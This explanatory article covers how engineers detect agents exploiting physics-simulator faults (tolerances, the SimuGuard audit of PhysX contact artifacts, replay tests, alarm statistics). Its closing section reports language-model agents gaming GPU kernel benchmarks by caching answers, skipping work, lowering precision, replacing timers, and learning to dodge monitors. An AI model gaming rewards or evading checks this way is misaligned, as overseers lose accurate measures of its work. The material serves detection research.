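With a time step of 1 ms, a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a sliding speed of 1 metre per second, the cube hovers 0.4 mm above the surface. Hovering satisfies non-penetration but violates the rule that bodies push on each other only when they touch. The cube also bounced, and its energy differed significantly from the exact solution. Only the solver that enforced all the standard laws of contact and friction matched that solution closely.

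They then placed a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 gram cube. Solvers that treat one contact at a time, which many engines have used by default, reached their limit of 10,000 iterations without finding forces that satisfied the contact laws. Solvers that treat all the contacts together succeeded. Errors shrank as the masses became more similar, so violations will probably be larger when a heavy robot handles light objects.

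Few papers on newer engines report how far simulated bodies penetrate each other. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and the simulators behind them, and found only two engines whose own papers reported a penetration depth. In one test, a simulated humanoid dropped onto the floor overlapped it by tens of millimetres in MuJoCo and not at all in Dojo, an engine with hard contacts. Abuelsamen warns against ranking engines by such figures, because other papers measured different objects under different loads. None of the surveyed papers reported how far a fingertip sinks into an object it grips, which an engineer would need to know for a bonus like `1 / distance`.

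The depth is not difficult to measure. According to Abuelsamen, NVIDIA's code for assembly tasks already computes it in every copy of the environment and reduces the reward as it approaches a millimetre. The engineer has to repeat the measurement after changing the physics, even if the simulator's name stays the same. Isaac Lab, a popular training framework, can run either PhysX or a version of MuJoCo, and the two make different contact errors.

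### Measuring a tolerance and carrying it into the proof

Engineers can estimate how much a simulator normally violates the invariants by running scripted policies that don't learn. Useful scripts include standing still, sending random motor commands, dropping objects from the greatest expected height, and pushing every joint against its limit at full torque. For each invariant, they record the worst violation and set the tolerance somewhat above it.

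A learning agent is unsuitable for setting the tolerance, because it may already have found a fault, and the tolerance would then permit the exploit. Scripts can also trigger faults, as Zhou and colleagues found with a benchmark's own demonstrations, and some stored starting states already contain deep overlaps. An engineer should therefore examine any outlier before raising the tolerance to include it. Rerunning the script with half the time step can help diagnose the outlier, because a purely numerical error should shrink, while an overlap caused by a contact spring will hardly change.

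The proof then has to use the weaker invariants. Take the earlier reward with three terms, whose bound was 27, and suppose the scripts gave these results:

| Invariant | Worst violation in scripts | Tolerance | Bound on its term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls do not overlap | 1.3 mm | 2 mm | `near`: 20 rises to 20.83 |
| Elbow stays below 2.5 radians | 0.06 radians | 0.1 radians | `reach`: 2 rises to 2.5 |
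| Ball's kinetic energy is at most 50 J | 1.2 J | 2 J | `speed`: 5 rises to 5.10 |

The new bound is about 28.4, an increase of 5%. It holds on every step that passes a monitor with the same tolerances, even if those tolerances were based on poor measurements.

The scripted runs provide little evidence about rare events. If none of 3,000 independent episodes exceeds the tolerance, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 would. At that rate, there could still be about four false alarms each time 4,096 parallel environments finish an episode. The estimate also applies only to the scripts' behaviour. A trained agent will probably move faster and press harder, so the engineer may have to investigate the first alarms in training, adjust the tolerance and prove the bound again.

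### Gains inside the tolerance

Allowing a tolerance lets an agent exploit the simulator within it. With the tolerances in the table, the agent can exceed the old bound of 27 by up to 1.4 points on every step, or about 1,400 points over 1,000 steps, without raising an alarm. Training will favour this if the agent can press the balls together or push the elbow against its limit while giving up little reward.

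Small energy gains can matter more because they add up, as they did for the puck. A per-step tolerance of 0.08 J, just enough for the 50 J oscillator, would let a simulator add 80 J over 1,000 steps. An energy cap would detect the puck's gain, but a walking robot might use the extra energy as fast as it gains it and stay under the cap.

Comparing a robot's energy with all the work its motors have done since the start of the episode doesn't solve this. Suppose the motors have supplied 500 J and friction has removed 480 J. The robot has 20 J left, so the comparison would let it gain another 480 J from a fault. A better running total, S, forgets past losses:

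S⁺ = max(0, S + change in energy − work done by the motors).

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, which the engineer can also measure with scripts. With a limit of 2 J and no friction, a steady gain of 0.009 J per step triggers an alarm after 223 steps. If friction removes the energy within the same step, S stays at zero and the monitor does not detect the gain. To detect it, the monitor would have to calculate the friction losses separately and add them back.

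Engineers can also log violations that stay within the tolerance. If the balls overlapped by about 1 mm in the scripted runs and a trained agent keeps the overlap at 1.9 mm for most of an episode, this triggers no alarm, but the agent may well be earning reward because the contact is soft.

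## Whether a broken invariant shows that the agent is exploiting the simulator

A broken invariant is evidence of an error in the simulator, but exploitation also requires that the agent gain reward from that error. A monitor sometimes raises an alarm when the agent has gained nothing. An agent can also earn reward from a soft contact without triggering an alarm, by staying within the monitor's tolerance.

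The best evidence on how broken invariants relate to exploitation comes from Zhou and colleagues, who built an auditing tool, SimuGuard, and attached it to five robot benchmarks. They audited finished policies during evaluation, so none of the agents was learning from the faults it encountered.

### A can that left its basket at 22 metres per second

One task in the benchmark RoboTwin 2.0 is to put a can in a basket. In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA placed the can correctly and let go. In one 4 ms physics step, the can's speed then rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark counted the episode as a failure of the policy.

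The can weighs 10 grams, so reaching 22 metres per second gave it about ½ × 0.01 × 22² = 2.4 J that no motor supplied. An energy balance for the whole scene could easily miss this. With a tolerance of 2 J, it would only just detect the gain. A more typical ejection on this task changed the can's velocity by 4.36 metres per second, which takes about 0.1 J from rest, and the same tolerance would miss it. A monitor for light objects therefore needs a separate balance for each body, with a tolerance that depends on the body's mass.

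SimuGuard compares speeds instead. It looks for "contact artifacts", meaning motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot's touch nor gravity explains. An event has to pass three stages:

1. **Sudden motion.** The object's velocity jumps by 0.35 m/s or more in one 4 ms step, its speed is above 0.5 m/s, and its last contact with another body was no more than 40 ms ago. Over the next 240 ms it must also cover 4 cm or more, and either spend 16 ms in free flight or remain in violent contact with the container.
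2. **Gravity.** The tool takes the object's peak speed over the next 0.1 seconds and compares it with √(2gΔz), the speed of a free fall through the height Δz that the object has dropped. It keeps the event only if the peak is more than 1.5 times the free-fall speed.
3. **Carriers.** If the robot pushes a basket across the floor, the bread inside moves too. The tool looks for bodies that were in contact with both the robot and the object during the previous 40 ms. An event survives only if the object reaches at least 1.5 times the speed of the fastest of them.

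A velocity change of 0.35 m/s in 4 ms is an acceleration of about nine times gravity. The free-fall speed, √(2gΔz), follows from conservation of energy by setting mgΔz equal to ½mv². A can that drops 20 cm reaches about 2 m/s, and the tool multiplies this by 1.5, so it ignores the can below about 3 m/s. Since energy grows with the square of speed, this allows 2.25 times the energy of the fall.

The gravity stage matters most in tasks where robots drop things. In a task of throwing bottles into a bin, it removed all 20 events the first stage had flagged. On 60 episodes from six other tasks, it raised the detector's agreement with human reviewers from 39 to 58.

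### Replaying an episode with one setting changed

Zhou and colleagues tested whether an artifact determined an episode's outcome by replaying the episode without it. SimuGuard records the motor commands at every physics step, then rebuilds the scene from its random seed and applies the same commands from the beginning, which reproduces the original motion bit for bit. Starting from a state saved just before the artifact would take less time, but PhysX can't restore a saved state exactly once bodies are touching. Trajectories restored that way drifted apart by millimetres to centimetres.

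For the test, the tool changes one solver setting. From 0.1 seconds before the artifact until 0.2 seconds after it, PhysX can push the ejected object out of an overlap at no more than 1 metre per second. Everything before the change is identical to the recording, and the benchmark's own success check scores the result.

Zhou and colleagues did this for five RoboTwin tasks that involve baskets or stacked bowls. LingBot-VA failed 44 of its 260 episodes on these tasks, and 40 of the failures contained an artifact. When they replayed those 40 with the limit, 21 succeeded. Another 19 episodes had succeeded despite containing an artifact, and 10 of these failed on replay. In some successful episodes, the can may have flown up and landed back in the basket.

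If a success counts as a reward of 1 and a failure as 0, the artifacts lowered LingBot-VA's reward in 21 episodes and raised it in 10, a net loss of about 0.19 per affected episode. Removing the artifact made no difference in the other 28. A second policy, HyVLA, had only ten affected episodes. When the artifacts were removed, four of its failures became successes and three of its successes became failures, too few changes to show whether the artifacts helped or hurt it overall.

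The limit could have changed outcomes for reasons unrelated to the artifacts. As a control, Zhou and colleagues applied it when the gripper first touched an object in 133 episodes without artifacts, and no outcome changed.

RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations had the same fault. The benchmark runs a script before each episode and skips the scene if the script fails. On the can task it skipped 22 scenes, and in 16 of them the script's attempt contained an artifact. With the limit, 13 of those 16 attempts succeeded. The script is given the exact position of every object and does not learn from reward, so these violations cannot come from an agent learning to exploit the simulator.

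### A false overlap in PhysX

The ejections came from an error in collision detection. To find the distance between two shapes, PhysX builds triangles from points a, b and c, and discards any triangle too thin to be useful. Version 5.3.1, which RoboTwin uses, discards a triangle when

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

with lengths in metres. The left-hand side is four times the square of the triangle's area, so the test rejects small triangles as well as thin ones. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm already fails it. When this happened with the small pieces that make up a basket wall, PhysX could pick the wrong points and report a deep overlap between bodies that were not touching. The median reported overlap at the start of an artifact on the can task was 21.5 mm. In 35 episodes that the researchers traced, the two pieces were actually a median of 15 mm apart.

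PhysX then removed the supposed overlap in one step. Moving 21.5 mm in 4 ms takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second, which is why the can shot out.

The non-penetration invariant therefore held just before these ejections. A monitor that calculated the distance between the bodies itself would have found nothing wrong, while one that relied on the engine's contact report would have reported an overlap that did not exist. Comparing the two would have exposed the fault. The same comparison could be useful in MuJoCo, which in one episode reported a contact 242.8 mm deep between a mug and a microwave plate, although its own distance query gave 1.4 mm.

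PhysX 5.4.0 uses a much smaller threshold, 2⁻⁴⁶. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it removed all 20 false contacts and kept all 4 real ones. In new episodes on the five tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 out of 100 with the smaller threshold and 89 without it. Episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. On 39 other tasks, its success rate hardly changed.

If LingBot-VA had been relying on the fault, we would expect the repair to lower its score. The repair also raised the rank correlation between simulated success and success on a real robot from 0.40 to 0.97 across five policies, although five are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

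### Violations with no agent present

Zhou and colleagues also ran a stress test without a robot. They placed the can at rest in 300 positions in and around the basket wall, most of which made the can overlap the wall by at least 5 mm, and let each engine separate the two. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and travelled 4 cm.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Median exit speed |
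|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default contact | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contact | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

The same overlap can therefore produce an alarm nearly every time or never, depending on one solver setting. A difference in alarm counts between two engines is thus weak evidence of a difference between the agents trained in them.

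Some violations occur before the agent acts. LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, comes with 2,000 stored starting states, and in 650 of them objects begin inside the floor or a table, by up to 37.7 mm. MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.83 metres per second, and they come to rest before the policy takes its first action. A penetration monitor would flag every episode that starts from one of these 650 states. The policy that Zhou and colleagues tested succeeded in 96.2% of the 130 episodes that started this way and in 94.8% of the other 270, so the fault made little difference to the score.

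### A test for exploitation

In these benchmarks, a violation was good evidence of a simulator fault but poor evidence that the agent was exploiting the simulator. Two further measurements would help an engineer distinguish faults from exploitation during training.

The first is whether the reward falls when the violation is removed. The engineer replays the episode with the fault suppressed and calculates

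gain = recorded return − return on replay.

A positive gain means that the violation helped the agent. For the can that flew out of the basket, the gain was −1, because the replay turned a failure into a success. For the puck that a collision fault threw upwards at 8 metres per second, the gain would be about 340 points, because the puck would otherwise have stayed on the floor. The comparison has to cover the rest of the episode.

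In this test, the change should be brief and affect as few bodies as possible. When Zhou and colleagues kept the speed limit on throughout new episodes, LingBot-VA's success rate on one basket task fell from 90% to 50%, although only two of its 20 original episodes on that task contained an artifact. Replaying old commands in the repaired engine was also unreliable, because the new threshold slightly changed ordinary grasps. Of the 197 successful episodes that SimuGuard had not flagged, 27 failed on replay. A fall in reward alone doesn't show that the agent was exploiting a fault, so the test needs episodes without violations as a control.

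If the agent chooses new actions after the change, the outcome can differ by chance. In one experiment, LingBot-VA took control one second before the artifact in 21 failed episodes. It succeeded in 15 of them when the researchers capped the object's speed, but also in 10 when they changed nothing.

The second measurement is whether violations become more frequent as training proceeds. If a fault increases the agent's reward, training should make the agent trigger it more often. The engineer should count violations per opportunity, such as per can placed, and compare saved versions of the agent from different stages of training. A rising total is not enough by itself, because an agent that learns to put cans in baskets will trigger more ejections simply by reaching the basket more often.

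| | Violations per opportunity rise | Violations per opportunity stay level or fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward falls on replay** | Probably exploitation | Probably lucky accidents, which training may start to reinforce |
| **Reward stays the same or rises on replay** | Probably a side effect of faster or rougher motion | A fault that does not help the agent |

LingBot-VA's ten lucky successes would belong in the top right cell if their frequency stayed constant. They are worth fixing before training continues, because the agent might learn to repeat them.

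No published study appears to have made both measurements during training. Even simple records are rare. In the survey of robot-hand methods, Abuelsamen found only one method, TopoRetarget, with penetration among its reported results. Penetration was measured in the reference motions the policy was supposed to copy, but not again after the policy had run.

Some violations are likely to increase the agent's reward. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that soft contact can let a part slide into a tight hole where a real part would jam. An agent rewarded for inserting the part would then benefit from the part overlapping the walls of the hole. Replaying the insertion with stiffer contact would show whether the agent needed that overlap to succeed.

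A learned simulator may have no single setting that removes the fault, so the replay has to take place in a different simulator. For example, Singh's walking policies almost never fell in the learned simulators but always fell in MuJoCo. When Singh gave the learned simulators the true motion leading up to real falls, they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. This error favours the policy. Singh describes the result as model exploitation, and it did not require any physical invariant to fail.

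### How many alarms are real

SimuGuard's accuracy varied greatly between benchmarks. On the can task, five robotics engineers watched 40 clips that the detector had flagged and 20 difficult clips that it had not, without knowing which were which. They judged the motion physically implausible in 37 of the 40 flagged clips and in none of the unflagged ones.

The results were much worse on two other platforms, RoboLab and RoboDojo. One of the researchers checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged episodes on each. Of the flagged episodes, 25 on RoboLab and 32 on RoboDojo contained a real artifact. After correcting for how common each type of event was, Zhou and colleagues estimated that 26% of all flags on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo were real. The detector missed only one artifact among the 200 unflagged episodes. These figures are based on one person's judgement, so they are less certain than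 those for the can task.

A few recurring causes produced many of the false alarms. On RoboLab, a shelf rack that slid on its table and a piece of fruit that started inside its plate accounted for 39 of the 100 flagged episodes, and only one of these was a real artifact. Fixing or excluding these two objects would raise the share of real artifacts in the sample from 25% to 39%.

On RoboDojo, deeper reported contacts were more likely to be real artifacts. Only 8 of the 62 flagged contacts shallower than 3 mm were real, compared with 24 of the 38 deeper ones. Keeping only the deep contacts raised the estimated precision from 30% to 65% and retained 71% of the real artifacts. The most reliable sign was an overlap that grew faster than the bodies moved, which was real in 15 of 18 cases. Two bodies that move 0.1 mm closer together can't overlap by 30 mm more, so it is a useful invariant that overlap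 can't grow faster than the bodies move, and it needs no assumption about how soft the contact is.

Penetration depth alone was a poor way to detect simulator artifacts. On RoboLab, Zhou and colleagues compared SimuGuard with a rule that flagged the same number of episodes, choosing those with the deepest penetration. Only 13% of the rule's flags were real artifacts, and it found 34% of the real artifacts, whereas SimuGuard found 84%. A reward bound that assumes limited overlap still needs a penetration monitor, because the bound stops applying when the overlap exceeds that limit, even if the motion looks normal. But the monitor's alarms would be a poor guide to which episodes to investigate for exploitation.

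All these figures measure whether the simulated motion was implausible. The share of alarms that indicate exploitation could be much lower. On RoboLab, for example, a separate rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes because an object seemed to stick to an open gripper. In 10 of the 20 clips the researchers checked, the object did stick to the gripper or pass through it. A sticky gripper could help an agent rewarded for lifting things, yet only 5 of the 179 flagged episodes succeeded.

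### Rare events in a long training run

Even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if exploitation is rare. Suppose training lasts a billion steps, counted across all copies of the environment. With one false alarm per million steps, there will be 1,000 false alarms. If the agent also exploits a fault 50 times and the monitor catches every case, the share of alarms that are real is

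50 / (50 + 1,000) ≈ 4.8%.

The engineer would have to reduce the false alarm rate to one per 20 million steps for half the alarms to be real. Alternatively, the engineer could filter the alarms with the replay test. If the test confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones, 45 real alarms and 50 false ones remain, so a confirmed alarm has nearly an even chance of being a case of exploitation.

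The timing of the alarms also helps distinguish real alarms from false ones. At one false alarm per million steps, we would expect about 10 in each period of 10 million steps. If false alarms are independent, the chance of 25 or more in a given period is about 1 in 20,000. Fifty real alarms spread evenly over the whole run would add only half an alarm per period, too few to notice. If the agent discovered the fault near the end and triggered it 50 times in the last 20 million steps, each of the last two periods would contain about 35 alarms. False alarms often come in clusters, so an engineer should group them by cause before calculating this probability.

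### The cost of monitoring every physics step

In RoboTwin's simulator, SimuGuard adds 7.5 to 11.6 ms of computing time to each physics step, which covers 4 ms of simulated time. Over a billion steps, this would add 87 to 134 days on a single process. The added time is easier to accept where the simulation is already slow. In Isaac Sim, which runs RoboDojo and RoboLab, recording took 3 to 7% of an episode's running time, and on LIBERO it increased the running time by 23%.

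Training usually relies on much faster simulation. According to *Physical AI*, Isaac Gym reported speedups of two to three orders of magnitude by keeping the physics and the training on one graphics processor. Copying every state off that processor for a monitor to check could remove much of that speedup.

Running a few simple checks on the graphics processor during training, and storing only the random seeds, motor commands and anything else an exact replay needs, would use fewer computing resources. The engineer could then replay the flagged episodes with the full detector switched on. Zhou and colleagues replayed 110 RoboLab episodes exactly, even though the benchmark had run its physics on a graphics processor, 20 episodes at a time. Exact replay may be harder with thousands of parallel copies of the simulation and a different physics engine, so it needs testing before training starts.

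### Programs that run faster than the chip allows

Similar questions arise when language models write code for graphics processors (GPUs). The model writes a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip, and its reward depends on how fast the kernel runs. Here the reward has a physical limit. A kernel has to perform a certain number of arithmetic operations and move a certain amount of data, so

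shortest possible time = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes / memory bandwidth).

Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends comparing measured times with this limit to check whether a kernel is doing real work. Its example multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100, which takes about 137 billion operations and moves about 96 megabytes. At the chip's published peak of about 989 trillion operations per second, the arithmetic needs at least 0.14 ms. The data transfer needs about 0.03 ms, so the limit is the longer time, 0.14 ms.

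This contract has the same form as the one for the puck. The assumption is that the kernel does all the required work, at a stated numerical precision, while the clock is running. The guarantee is that the kernel takes at least 0.14 ms. If the measured time is 0.05 ms, either the assumption is false or the calculated limit is wrong.

The start-up Wafer describes such a case on its blog. An agent wrote a kernel for AMD's MI300X chip that finished in 0.020 ms, which implied an arithmetic rate roughly ten times the chip's peak for 32-bit numbers. The kernel had requested 65,792 bytes of shared memory, 256 more than the hardware allows. The software that launches kernels accepted the request without reporting an error, and the kernel read uninitialised memory and returned garbage. The impossible speed exposed a fault, but the agent's error looks like an ordinary programming mistake.

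Exploitation is clearer in other cases. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), reported speedups sometimes exceeded a factor of 1,000 because the kernel could store its answer on the first run and return it on later ones. The stored answers still passed the correctness check. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train models to write kernels, warns that a model may write a kernel but never run it, which makes the timing misleading.

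In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) treat a time below the limit as an "audit signal" and check for both reward hacking and an error in the limit. Their limit depends only on the sizes of the arrays, not on the numbers in them, so a kernel could beat it without reward hacking if the data allow a shortcut. Using checks during execution and a language model that reviewed the code, they rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for reward hacking. The most common trick was to calculate with less precision than the task required. Others included replacing the timing functions.

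Their test program also copies the inputs to new memory addresses before every timed run, which makes it harder for a kernel to gain speed by using the addresses to look up stored answers. This resembles the replay test for a robot. If a kernel is fast only when the addresses repeat, its speed came from the timing procedure.

Checking results against a hardware limit misses most exploitation, however. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents*, flagged any kernel that ran more than 10% faster than the limit. The check seldom fired, because most of the kernels that skipped work were still slower than the limit. A reviewing language model and a check for kernels that only called existing libraries caught many more kernels. Without these filters, the mean speedup in one setup would have been 5.34 instead of 2.85. A reward bound for a robot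 likewise misses any exploit that keeps the reward within the bound.

In some tasks the apparent exploit was arguably legitimate. One problem asked for a matrix multiplication followed by several operations that together always gave zero. Agents noticed this and wrote kernels that returned zeros without doing the multiplication. Hari and colleagues accept that this could count as a valid optimisation, but they excluded the problem because it did not test what they wanted.

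They also found that once one attempt had used an exploit, later attempts tended to inherit it. In robot training, this kind of rise in frequency would point to exploitation, although here the agent was revising its own code, not learning through changes to its parameters.

Hari and colleagues repeated their experiments with the weakest model after adding instructions against library-only kernels and other kinds of gaming, with mixed results. In one setup, library-only attempts fell from 345 to 51, but attempts flagged for gaming rose from 50 to 95. Gaming became less common in two of the other three setups. Penalising alarms during training carries a similar risk, because the agent may learn to avoid the monitor instead of the fault.
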